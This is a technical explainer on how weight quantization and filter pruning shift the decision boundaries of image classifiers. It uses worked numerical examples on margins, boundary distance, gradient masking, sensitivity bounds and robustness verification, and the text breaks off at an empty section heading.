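# How Post-Training Quantization and Filter Pruning Change the Decision Boundaries of Image Classifiers

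## Quantization, filter pruning and decision boundaries explained

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which process the picture through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many weights, which are numbers set during training. A big network needs more memory and energy than a phone or camera has available, so engineers often compress it after training. Quantization stores the numbers with fewer bits, while filter pruning deletes whole groups of weights. Either method can leave test accuracy almost unchanged, but both change the function that the network computes. This moves its decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible pictures where the label changes. A picture that ends up closer to a boundary can change label after a very small alteration.

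### Scores, regions and boundaries

An image with n pixel values is a point in an n-dimensional space. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, n is 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. All the points that share a label form a decision region. Where two regions meet, the two highest scores tie. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where this happens. Other work defines a boundary for each pair of classes, i and j, as the set of points where their scores are equal. Parts of this pairwise boundary may not affect the label, because a third class has a higher score there.

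Defining the boundary as the points where two class scores are equal fails when scores change in jumps, because one score can pass another without ever equalling it. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a definition that still works, in which a point lies on the boundary between classes i and j if an arbitrarily small change to the input can switch the label from one to the other. This definition is safer for some quantized networks because their scores change in jumps.

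Two quantities can measure how secure a label is. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and it can be computed from one run of the network. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest input change that alters the label. Doubling every score doubles the logit margin but leaves the boundary distance unchanged, because the top scores still tie at the same inputs.

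In a toy classifier with two inputs, let the margin, the "cat" score minus the "dog" score, be 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. At the point (2, 1) the margin is 5. Moving the point by one unit can change the margin by at most 5, the length of the vector (3, 4), so the decision boundary is 5 / 5 = 1 unit away. The divisor is the sensitivity, the norm of the margin's gradient, which measures how fast the margin can change as the input moves. Doubling the scores doubles both the margin and the sensitivity, so the distance is still 10 / 10 = 1. Distance equals margin divided by sensitivity in any linear classifier, but in a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so the division gives only a local estimate.

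Compression can change the margin and the sensitivity together, so logit margins alone do not determine the distance to the decision boundary. In some networks, the margin is a fair stand-in for that distance. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared logit margins with estimated boundary distances in adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on images altered to cause errors. For most of these models, the two quantities ranked the test images similarly, with correlations of up to 0.86; two models on CIFAR-10 were exceptions. But this result ranks images within one network, so it does not show that a margin of 5 in a compressed copy corresponds to the same distance as a margin of 5 in the original.

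### Three meanings of "smooth"

People often ask whether compression makes a decision boundary smoother or rougher, but the answers refer to different properties. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) calls smoothness "a broad, vague, catch all term". The word is used for at least three properties.

One meaning of "smoothness" is low sensitivity, which the Lipschitz constant measures globally. This constant is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models at very low bit-widths, uses "smoothness" in this sense. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the top two scores, the distance to the decision boundary is at least the margin divided by L. A smaller L raises this bound only if the margin has not shrunk in proportion. Halving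 all the scores, for example, halves both L and the margin, so the bound stays the same.

Another is low curvature, the flatness of the boundary itself. To measure curvature, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, find the largest ball that touches each boundary point and still fits inside a decision region. They then take the smallest such radius over the whole boundary and invert it, so a flat boundary scores zero and a sphere of radius R scores 1/R. Curvature can also refer to the surface of the loss, the error measure that training minimizes, as a function of the picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training makes this surface much less curved. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, later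 measured the boundary directly in CIFAR-10 networks and found that adversarial training also flattens it.

In the remaining sense, a smooth boundary has no steps, folds or stray fragments. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) counts the separate same-label patches on flat two-dimensional cuts through the input space. Steps are hard to describe with the other two measures. A fine staircase that follows a slanted line has zero curvature along its treads and, by the ball measure, infinite curvature at its corners, but from far enough away it is indistinguishable from the line. Any statement about how rough a boundary is, whether it concerns bending, folding or stepping, therefore needs a stated scale.

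### Quantization

The most common scheme is the uniform quantizer, which Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) set out in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*. It divides a weight w by a step size s, rounds to the nearest whole number, clips the result to the range that b bits can hold, and multiplies back by s:

q(w) = s × clip(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

With 8 bits the whole numbers run from −128 to 127, and with 4 bits from −8 to 7. Here are three weights on both grids, with steps chosen so that each grid starts at −1.28:

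| Weight | 8 bits, s = 0.01 | 4 bits, s = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.437 | 44, giving 0.44 | 3, giving 0.48 |
| −0.062 | −6, giving −0.06 | 0, giving 0 |
| 1.230 | 123, giving 1.23 | 8, clipped to 7, giving 1.12 |

Rounding alone moves a weight by at most half a step, but clipping can move it further. At 4 bits, half a step is 0.08, and the last weight loses 0.11 to clipping. A larger step would avoid clipping that weight but would round all the others more coarsely.

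The choice of step size can matter more than the number of bits, so "8-bit" alone does not fully describe how a network was quantized. MobileNetV2, a network built for phones, has weights whose ranges differ widely between channels. When Nagel and colleagues quantized it to 8 bits with a single step size for each layer, its accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, fell from 71.72% to 0.12%. With a separate step size for each output channel, it fell only to 70.65%.

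Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the numbers in a trained network without retraining it. Its two forms affect the decision boundary somewhat differently. Weight-only PTQ rounds the weights but leaves the activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each image, in full precision. The network remains the same kind of function with slightly different constants. Its scores still vary continuously with the image, so the rounding moves the boundary but adds no steps to it.

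Weight-and-activation PTQ also rounds the intermediate values (activations) as the network runs. A tiny change to the image may have no effect until some activation crosses a rounding threshold and jumps to another value. If every path from image to scores passes through a rounded activation, the scores can take only finitely many values and stay constant over small patches of input space. The gradient of a rounding operation is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient-based attacks can fail even when the decision boundary is no farther from the image than before quantization, an effect called gradient masking.

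Quantization-aware training (QAT) includes rounding in the training loop. The forward pass uses rounded numbers, and the backward pass treats the derivative of rounding as 1, an approximation called the straight-through estimator. The weights then adapt to the rounding, which usually restores accuracy at low bit-widths. However, a QAT network differs from its original in both the rounding and the extra training, so comparing their decision boundaries does not separate the two effects.

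### Filter pruning

A convolutional layer consists of filters. Each filter slides over all the input channels and produces one output channel, a map of where some pattern occurs. Filter pruning removes entire filters, and the standard recipe comes from Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*:

1. For each filter in a layer, add up the absolute values of its weights. This sum is the filter's L1 norm.
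2. Rank the filters by that sum.
3. Delete the lowest-ranked filters together with their output channels.
4. In the next layer, delete the slices of every filter that used to read those channels.
5. Copy the remaining weights into a new, smaller network, and then fine-tune it or leave it as it is.

Suppose a layer has 64 input channels and 128 filters of 3 × 3, so each filter holds 576 weights. Deleting 32 filters removes 18,432 weights from this layer and 288 from each 3 × 3 filter in the next, and cuts the computation in each layer by a quarter. Ranking filters by the size of their weights relies on a rule of thumb that small weights produce weak outputs, but Li and colleagues found that it worked better than deleting filters at random. In networks with shortcut connections, such as ResNets, layers whose outputs are added together must keep the same number of channels.

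Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network and leaves the network's shape unchanged, so it speeds up computation only with software or hardware that can skip zeros. Filter pruning removes whole filters, leaving a smaller ordinary network that runs faster without such support. It is also coarser, because it removes a filter's large weights along with its small ones.

Pruned networks are nearly always fine-tuned afterwards. Li and colleagues removed 64% of the parameters of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and retrained it on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), a quarter of the original training. Test error fell from 6.75% to 6.60%, though this is slightly optimistic because they report the best result reached during retraining. Later work with the same ranking rule had worse results. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed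 networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) pruned ResNets on a small set of office photographs, retrained them for 100 epochs, and found that accuracy still dropped as they pruned more. The same study quantized its networks to 8 bits without retraining them. Such comparisons are common, and they test the effect of retraining as much as the difference between pruning and quantization.

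### Small perturbations and how attacks find them

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. A perturbation that changes every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), so budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. In the toy classifier above, the boundary is 1 unit away in L2 and about 0.71 in L-infinity.

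The direction of a perturbation matters even more than its size. A worst-case perturbation points toward the nearest part of the boundary, while random noise can point anywhere. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √n times as large as the worst-case one to change the label, where n is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the factor is about 55. A network can therefore classify an image correctly under heavy random noise even when the boundary is very close. The boundary is also close in directions other than the nearest one. Paiton and colleagues searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions around each image and found that the distance to the boundary increased only slowly from one to the next. Random noise can still miss these directions because they are only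 50 out of 3,072.

Researchers find worst-case directions with search procedures called attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same small amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind and brings the picture back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

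FGSM and PGD are usually used to measure adversarial accuracy, the share of images that a network still labels correctly when attacked with perturbations up to a fixed size. DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary. A successful attack shows only that the boundary is no farther away than the perturbation it found, so weak attacks can greatly overestimate the distance. For one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's norm, while FGSM needed 12%. DeepFool's perturbations are often not the smallest possible either. The smallest perturbation must be perpendicular to the boundary, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) showed that DeepFool's often are not.

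### Why clean accuracy cannot reveal a moved boundary

Test accuracy is calculated from the predicted labels of a finite set of test images. A decision boundary can shift or turn without changing the accuracy, as long as it doesn't cross any of those images.

Pruning the toy classifier's second weight changes the gap to 3x₁ − 5. At (2, 1) the gap is now 1, which is still positive, so the label is still "cat". However, the boundary is now vertical instead of slanted, and its distance from the point has fallen from 1 unit to a third of a unit. Lowering x₁ by 0.5 now changes the label to "dog", while the original classifier would still label the point "cat".

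Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when predicted labels change, because new errors and corrected ones cancel out. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) rounded the weights of a small CIFAR-10 network to 6 bits without retraining. Accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points, but the flip rate, the proportion of test images whose predicted label changed, was 5.3%. The original network was only about 70% accurate, so many wrong answers could change to other wrong answers without affecting accuracy. A stronger classifier might show a smaller discrepancy.

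A network's accuracy can improve while its decision boundary moves closer to the images. Mickisch and colleagues tracked networks during ordinary training on three image datasets and found that, after the first epoch, the average distance from images to the boundary shrank while test error was still falling. They measured these distances with DeepFool, which gives upper bounds. Their finding is consistent with more recent measurements by Paiton and colleagues on 100 test images, in which boundary distance depended much more on how a network was trained than on how accurate it was.

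## Calculating how rounding weights or deleting filters moves a boundary

In a deep network, dividing the gap between two scores by the gap's sensitivity gives a local estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. With one more step, the same division estimates how far the boundary moves when an engineer rounds the weights or deletes a filter.

### Distance and displacement

Let g(x) be the "cat" score minus the "dog" score for an image x, so that the boundary between the two classes lies where g(x) = 0. For a small change r to the image,

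g(x + r) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · r

where the gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast g changes with each pixel value. The changed image reaches the boundary when the second term cancels the first. A step of fixed length lowers g fastest if it points straight against the gradient, and each unit of such a step lowers g by ‖∇g(x)‖. The shortest route to the boundary therefore has length

distance ≈ |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖

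DeepFool uses this formula at every step. With more than two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the ratio for each rival class and keep the smallest, because the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For example, if one rival's score is 2 lower and its sensitivity is 4, its boundary is 0.5 units away, while a rival whose score is 3 lower with a sensitivity of 10 has a boundary only 0.3 units away.

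The formula also works for other ways of measuring the change. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018), which uses the estimate to train networks with more distant boundaries, divides the gap by the dual norm of the gradient. For L-infinity changes, where only the largest pixel change counts, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks. These first-order estimates use only the value and slope of g at one point. They rely on the boundary being nearly straight close to the image, which Mickisch and colleagues describe as a hypothesis from the early literature on adversarial attacks.

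Now compress the network, and let the new gap be g + Δ. At a point on the old boundary g is zero, so the compressed network's gap there is Δ. The new boundary lies where a step along the gradient cancels Δ:

displacement ≈ −Δ / ‖∇g‖

A positive value means that the boundary moves toward the "cat" side. Kiselev's *Boundary-Aware Quantization* uses this formula to estimate the effect of rounding, but the derivation doesn't depend on what caused Δ, so the formula also applies to deleting a filter as long as Δ is small. Kiselev also proposes a warning signal, the size of the displacement divided by the original distance. The gradient cancels, leaving |Δ| / |g|, the fraction by which compression changed the gap.

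The displacement formula assumes that compression leaves the gradient alone. If the gradient changes too, the distance from x to the new boundary is roughly

new distance ≈ |g + Δ| / ‖∇g + ∇Δ‖

so compression can shift the boundary through Δ and turn it through ∇Δ.

The displacement has the gradient in its denominator, so the boundary moves farthest where g is flat, meaning that the gap between the scores changes slowly as the image crosses from one region to the other. This flatness is separate from the boundary's curvature, since a boundary with low curvature can still run through steep parts of g. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves the boundary by 0.08 units where the gradient norm is 1.26, and by 1 unit where it is 0.1. Kiselev gives a general bound: if compression changes the gap by at most ε, and the gradient norm near a smooth stretch of boundary is at least μ, that stretch stays within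 a distance proportional to ε/μ. The guarantee fails as μ approaches zero, and whole pieces of boundary can then appear or vanish. For example, if a small "dog" patch sits inside the "cat" region and g dips only to −0.05 at its centre, raising g by 0.1 erases the patch.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs and three hidden units. Each unit applies a ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

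g = 0.9 relu(x₁) − 0.7 relu(x₂) + 0.3 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Keep both inputs positive, as raw pixel values are, so that the first two ReLUs change nothing. The third unit switches on only where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. At the point (1, 0.6) it is on and contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so

g = 0.90 − 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.66

The gradient there is (0.9 + 0.3, −0.7 + 0.3) = (1.2, −0.4), with norm 1.265, so the distance is 0.66 / 1.265 = 0.522. This distance is exact because the nearest boundary point, (0.505, 0.765), lies on the same linear piece of g. Lower down, where the third unit is off, the gradient is (0.9, −0.7) and the boundary has a different slope. The two straight pieces of the boundary meet at a fold at (0.4375, 0.5625).

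Rounding the three weights to multiples of 0.4 turns 0.9, −0.7 and 0.3 into 0.8, −0.8 and 0.4. Deleting the third unit removes the last term and leaves the other weights unchanged.

| Network | Gap at (1, 0.6) | Gradient | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | (1.2, −0.4) | 0.522 | 0.41 | (0.4375, 0.5625) |
| Weights rounded | 0.56 | (1.2, −0.4) | 0.443 | 0.35 | (0.5, 0.5) |
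| Third unit deleted | 0.48 | (0.9, −0.7) | 0.421 | 0.30 | none |

Rounding happens to leave the gradient at this point unchanged because the weight errors cancel in both of its entries. The nearby boundary therefore shifts parallel to itself, and the displacement formula gives the exact distance, 0.10 / 1.265 = 0.079. Below the fold, the boundary turns by about 7 degrees, which sharpens the bend at the fold from 19 degrees to 27.

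Deletion turns the nearby boundary by about 19 degrees and straightens the fold. The displacement formula overestimates the shift here, predicting that the boundary comes 0.142 units closer when it actually comes 0.101 units closer, because the gradient has shrunk as well as turned. The difference between deletion and rounding depends on the norm. Deletion leaves 81% of the original distance in L2 and 73% in L-infinity, while rounding leaves 85% in both.

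These results depend on the numbers chosen. With a finer step of 0.25, rounding raises the gap from 0.66 to 0.70, but the distance falls slightly, to 0.520, because the sensitivity also rises. Changing the third weight from 0.3 to −0.3 reverses the ranking of the two methods. The distance before rounding or deletion is then 0.257. Rounding to multiples of 0.4 reduces it to 0.063, whereas deleting the third unit increases it to 0.421, because that unit had moved the boundary closer to the point.

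### When a label is certain to survive

Suppose compression changes no class score by more than η for a given image. The correct class loses at most η and the closest competing class gains at most η, so the logit margin shrinks by at most 2η. The label therefore stays the same if the margin was larger than 2η before compression. Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) prove this rule for quantized networks in *When Bits Break Recourse*, but the argument holds for any change to the scores, including one caused by deleting a filter.

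The rule is conservative because only changes in the scores relative to each other affect the predicted class. If the top two scores are 5 and 3 and both fall by 1.5, the margin is still 2, but 2η is 3, so the rule gives no guarantee.

In the original network, an input's distance to the boundary is at least m / L, where m is the margin and L is the Lipschitz constant of the score gaps. If compression changes no score by more than η within that distance of the input, the new boundary is at least (m − 2η) / L away. With m = 5, L = 5 and η = 1, the guaranteed distance falls from 1 unit to 0.6.

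Inputs that have just crossed a boundary have small margins, so the rule protects few of them. Yahyati and colleagues study such inputs because they matter for recourse, the smallest change that would give someone a different decision. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they edited images until the original network gave a chosen label, then tried the same edits on networks retrained with rounding. At an average of 8 bits, 5.2% of the edits no longer produced the chosen label, and at 4 bits 12.6% no longer did, although the 8-bit and 4-bit networks differed in accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

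*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports how margins change in practice, using a text model that picks one answer from a list of options. After weight rounding, each margin was close to its old value plus a constant, which was −0.02 at 8 bits and −1.23 at 3 bits, with much more scatter at 3 bits. Deleting the top eight layers instead shrank the spread of the margins to about a tenth of what it was, but only 2.4% of the answers changed. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor can't change a label, so changes in margin overstate the damage from that kind of deletion. Image classifiers may behave differently, and deleting a layer is coarser than deleting a filter.

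### What limits on sensitivity can and cannot show

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so in a plain ReLU network the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change with the input. This limit also applies to convolutional layers, because a convolution is multiplication by a large matrix that repeats the filter's weights at every position.

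Deleting rows or columns cannot raise a spectral norm. Deleting a row removes one entry from the output vector, which cannot make that vector longer. Deleting a column is equivalent to restricting the inputs to those with a zero in that position, which cannot increase the largest stretch. Filter pruning deletes a block of rows in one layer and the matching columns in the next, so it can't raise the product for such a network if the remaining weights stay the same.

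In the worked example, the output weights (0.9, −0.7, 0.3) have a norm of 1.179. Rounding the weights changes the norm to 1.200, and deleting a filter from the original network changes it to 1.140.

Rounding shifts each singular value of a layer by at most the spectral norm of E, the matrix of rounding errors. This limits how much the layer's own spectral norm, its largest singular value, can rise. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this standard result in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* to study low-precision training of language models. They treat the rounding errors as independent, in which case the norm of E grows with the square root of the layer's width.

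Consider a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, whose largest weight is 0.35. At 4 bits the step is 0.35 / 7 = 0.05. An error spread evenly over half a step either way has a standard deviation of 0.05 / √12, or 0.0144, and a random square matrix of this width has a spectral norm of about 2√256 = 32 times the standard deviation of its entries. That gives

- 4 bits: 32 × 0.0144 ≈ 0.46
- 8 bits: 32 × 0.0008 ≈ 0.025

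A layer of independent weights with a bell-shaped distribution and the same maximum would have a spectral norm of about 2.6, so the norm of the rounding error would be 18% of the layer's norm at 4 bits and 1% at 8. Rounding to 4 bits would raise the layer's norm to only about 2.64, an increase much smaller than the error's norm of 0.46, because independent errors seldom line up with the direction that the layer stretches most.

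The random estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. *Quantize What Counts* (2025), a study of quantized language models, derives an upper bound without that assumption, equal to half a step times the square root of the number of weights. For the same layer at 4 bits, this bound is 6.4, fourteen times the random estimate. The bound allows for errors that all push in the same direction, which ordinary rounding is unlikely to produce in a trained layer.

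Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, use the norm of the rounding error to decide which layers need more bits. They split the change in a layer's output into three terms. If rounding changes the weights from W to W + ΔW, and an attack changes the layer's input from x to x + Δx, the output changes by

WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The term WΔx is the original layer's response to the attack, and ΔWx is the effect of rounding on the clean input. Song and colleagues drop the joint term ΔWΔx, which they consider small. But in a linear classifier, ΔWx shifts the boundary and ΔWΔx turns it, so dropping the joint term means treating every displacement as a parallel shift. This approximation is accurate for the rounded network at the point in the worked example, but it would miss the 19-degree turn after deletion.

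To bound the change in the final scores, Yahyati and colleagues replace the layers with their rounded versions one at a time and add up the changes. Each layer contributes at most the norm of its rounding error, times the length of its input vector, times the sensitivity limits of all later layers. Rounding the activations adds a similar term for each layer. Each extra bit of precision roughly halves a layer's contribution.

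This bound is usually too loose to use in the survival rule. Take five layers like the one above, each with a norm of 2.6, and an input vector of length 10. At 8 bits, the first layer alone contributes up to 0.025 × 10 × 2.6⁴, or about 11. Even without counting the other four layers, only labels with a margin above 22 would be safe. Yahyati and colleagues therefore also estimate the largest score change by sampling points near an input. Sampling can miss the worst point, so the estimate is useful for comparing networks but doesn't prove a bound for any of them.

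#### Why a lower limit can come with a closer boundary

A limit on sensitivity alone does not determine the distance to the boundary, because the score gap also changes. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) bounds this distance using both the score and the properties of the network.

In the worked example, the limit on sensitivity is the product of the two layers' norms. Dividing the gap by this limit gives a guaranteed minimum distance:

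| Network | Limit on sensitivity | Guaranteed distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 | 0.323 | 0.522 |
| Weights rounded | 2.08 | 0.269 | 0.443 |
| Third unit deleted | 1.14 | 0.421 | 0.421 |

Deletion raises the guaranteed distance by almost a third but lowers the true distance by a fifth. The guaranteed distance rises only because it was below the true distance for the original network and equals it for the pruned one.

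Deletion can also increase the sensitivity itself, even as the limit on it falls. This happens when the deleted unit had been cancelling another one. Consider

g = relu(x₁) + 4 relu(x₂ − 0.1) − 4 relu(x₂ − 0.1) − 0.5

at the point (1, 0.2). The middle terms cancel, so g depends only on x₁. The gap is 0.5, the sensitivity is 1 and the boundary is 0.5 units away. Deleting the unit with weight +4 leaves a gap of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 4.12, and the boundary is now only 0.024 units away. Meanwhile, the product of the spectral norms has dropped from 8.1 to 4.1. Exact cancellation like this is contrived, but hidden units in real networks often have opposing effects on a score, and a pruning rule that ranks filters by the size of their weights takes no account of it.

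The guarantee for deletion also stops holding once training resumes, because fine-tuning can increase any of the remaining weights. Even without fine-tuning, recalculating normalization statistics can scale channels up. Most published filter-pruned networks have been fine-tuned, so the argument about rows and columns is of little use for analyzing their boundaries.

### Folds and steps

A ReLU network computes a continuous, piecewise linear function. It divides the input space into regions and is linear on each. The decision boundary is straight within a region and can bend where it crosses into another, which is where some unit switches on or off.

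Weight-only rounding keeps this structure. It moves the switching surfaces and changes the slopes, so the boundary folds in slightly different places and at different angles, as in the worked example. At low bit-widths, rounding also sets many weights to exactly zero. Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, found that on average 13% of the weights in a library of pretrained models became zero at 8 bits and 35% at 4 bits. If all the weights leading out of a unit round to zero, its folds disappear, as they would if the unit were deleted.

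Deleting a filter removes all of its switching surfaces. A filter that slides over a 32 × 32 map has 1,024 copies of the same unit, one for each position, and each copy can fold the boundary. The boundary often has fewer folds after pruning, but not always. In the cancellation example, the original boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0.5. Deleting one unit bends it at (0.5, 0.1), because that unit's fold had cancelled the other's. In a deep network, deleting an early filter also moves the switching surfaces of later layers, and the boundary may then cross some that it used to miss.

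Compression can also rearrange the points where several regions meet. Kiselev illustrates this with four regions that touch at a single point, like the corners of four tiles. Changing one of the four scores by a small amount δ splits this point into two, each shared by three regions. The edge between the two points has length δ and is a new border between two regions that had touched only at a corner. Points where three regions meet are more stable, and a small change normally just moves them.

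Rounding the activations turns the function into a set of flat plateaus with jumps between them, so its boundary is a staircase that follows the edges of the plateaus. In the worked example, suppose the weights stay in full precision but the output of each hidden unit is rounded to a multiple of 0.2. At (1, 0.6) the three outputs are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, which are already multiples of 0.2, so the gap is still 0.66. Moving either input by 0.04 changes none of the rounded outputs, so the gap stays at exactly 0.66.

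The gradient on a plateau is zero, so calculating the first-order distance would require dividing by zero. Checking each plateau in turn instead shows that the label first changes at a distance of 0.500, slightly closer than the original 0.522. A gradient-based attack starting from (1, 0.6) would have no direction to follow and could fail even though the boundary is now closer to that point, which is a simple case of gradient masking.

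Real networks show the same behaviour. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, tried to reconstruct training images from palmprint classifiers that they had quantized to 8 bits without retraining. Their attack needed the gradient of its loss with respect to a generated image. In a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, that gradient was zero in all 20 recorded updates. In a ResNet-50, the software could not compute the gradient because the network's integer operations had no backward pass. An attacker can avoid both problems by taking gradients from a full-precision copy, so a zero gradient is not evidence that the boundary is far away.

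### Which method disturbs the weights more

Kuzmin and colleagues compared rounding with deletion at equal storage sizes. Starting from 16-bit weights, they matched 8-bit rounding with deleting half the weights, and 4-bit rounding with deleting three-quarters of them. They deleted the smallest individual weights rather than whole filters, and did not count the storage needed to record which weights were gone. That record takes at least one bit per original weight, so the comparison slightly favours pruning.

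For weights with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the ratio of signal to error is 19.1 decibels for 4-bit rounding and 5.6 decibels for 75% pruning. This means the squared error is about 1.2% of the total squared weight for rounding and 28% for pruning. Pruning causes more error because it sets most of the weights to zero, including many that are not very small, while rounding changes nearly every weight only slightly.

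Outliers narrow the gap between quantization error and pruning error. A few very large weights stretch the range that the quantizer's levels must cover, so every step is coarser, but they hardly affect the error from deleting the smallest weights. Kuzmin and colleagues modelled this with a heavy-tailed distribution and found that pruning had the smaller error only when outliers were severe and compression was extreme, at the equivalent of 2 or 3 bits per weight. They found the same pattern in the weights of 46 pretrained vision models and three language models.

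They then measured the error in the outputs of single layers instead of in the weights, without fine-tuning. Such a comparison normally depends on how good the rounding and pruning algorithms are. To avoid this, they calculated the best possible pruning exactly for small slices of ten layers, and a lower bound on the error of any rounding algorithm. At moderate compression, rounding mostly had the smaller output error, regardless of the algorithms. At high compression, the two methods were closer.

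Kuzmin and colleagues reason that deleting filters is one way of deleting weights, so the best filter pruning can't beat the best weight pruning. Wherever rounding beats weight pruning, it therefore also beats filter pruning, possibly by a much larger margin. Deleting half the filters in every layer leaves a quarter of the weights in a typical layer, because each remaining filter also loses half its input channels. If the filters have similar norms, this removes about 75% of the total squared weight, compared with 28% for deleting the same number of the smallest weights. Real filters differ in norm, so deleting the ones with the smallest norms removes somewhat less than 75%.

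Fine-tuning changes how rounding and pruning compare. After 20 epochs of retraining for both methods, a ResNet-18 had an ImageNet accuracy of 70.0% at 4 bits and 69.3% with the equivalent pruning, a small difference given how unequal the initial errors were. MobileNet-V2 recovered far less from pruning, reaching 48.0% against 70.9% with rounding. On ResNet-50, pruning was ahead at the equivalent of 2 bits, by 74.3% to 72.3%. In a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, fine-tuning after pruning tended to bring the activations back toward those of the original network, while quantization-aware training led to new ones. A network retrained with rounding can therefore be accurate and still compute a rather different function from the original, possibly with a different boundary.

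A more recent comparison on text, *Sirius-Tiamat*, counts changed decisions instead of errors in the weights. Rounding to 8 bits shrank the model to 477 MiB and changed 0.5% of its answers to familiar kinds of question. Removing a tenth of the units inside each feed-forward block, the closest counterpart to filter pruning, left the model at 761 MiB and changed 17.4%. Deleting the top four layers changed as few answers as 8-bit rounding but left the model at 710 MiB. The effect of rounding was also easier to predict. Rounding to 4 bits changed 11.0% of answers in the first model and 13.2% in a second model with a different architecture, whereas deleting six layers changed 3.7% in the first and 21.4% in the second.

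Even at equal storage, a smaller weight error does not guarantee a smaller boundary movement for a given image. In the worked example, rounding changes each of the three weights by 0.1, an error of length 0.17, while deletion gives an error of length 0.30. Changing the sign of the third weight leaves both lengths the same, but rounding then brings the boundary to a quarter of its original distance from the image, while deletion pushes it farther away.

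## Proofs of robustness for small quantized and pruned networks

For small networks, a complete verifier can determine exactly whether any change to an image within a given size alters its label. It either proves that no such change exists or returns a changed image that gets a different label. By comparison, first-order estimates describe the decision boundary only near a single point, and guarantees based on sensitivity limits are usually too loose to cover real images. The verifier's search can take hours per image, so researchers usually set a time limit, which leaves some images undecided.

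### How a complete verifier works

In a ReLU network, fixing which units are on makes the scores linear functions of the image. A linear-programming solver can then check whether any image within the allowed perturbation produces that pattern and gives another class the top score. The number of patterns can double with every unit, so a verifier first calculates the range of inputs that each unit can receive. A unit is stable, meaning it can't switch, if its range stays on one side of zero. The verifier splits the problem into on and off cases only for the unstable units, and discards a group of patterns once a bound shows that no other class can get the top score in that group.

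The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. If each input to the three-unit network from the earlier worked example can change by up to r from the point (1, 0.6), interval arithmetic shows that the gap between the two scores is at least 0.66 − 2.2r. This proves the label safe up to r = 0.30, although the boundary is 0.41 away in L-infinity distance. The interval bound is lower because it uses a high value of x₂ for the second unit and a low value for the third, and x₂ can't have both values at once. Between 0.30 and 0.41, an interval method alone can neither prove the label safe nor find an attack, while a complete verifier keeps splitting or tightening its bounds until it has an answer.

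Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers. Rounding changes the function and its decision boundary, so a proof for the original network may not hold for the rounded one. The proof would carry over if the margin stayed above twice the largest score change for every input within the perturbation budget, but that change is hard to bound tightly. Even ordinary floating-point rounding can matter. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a case in which Jia and Rinard attacked the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved the idealized version robust.

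### A boundary that moves back and forth as bits are added

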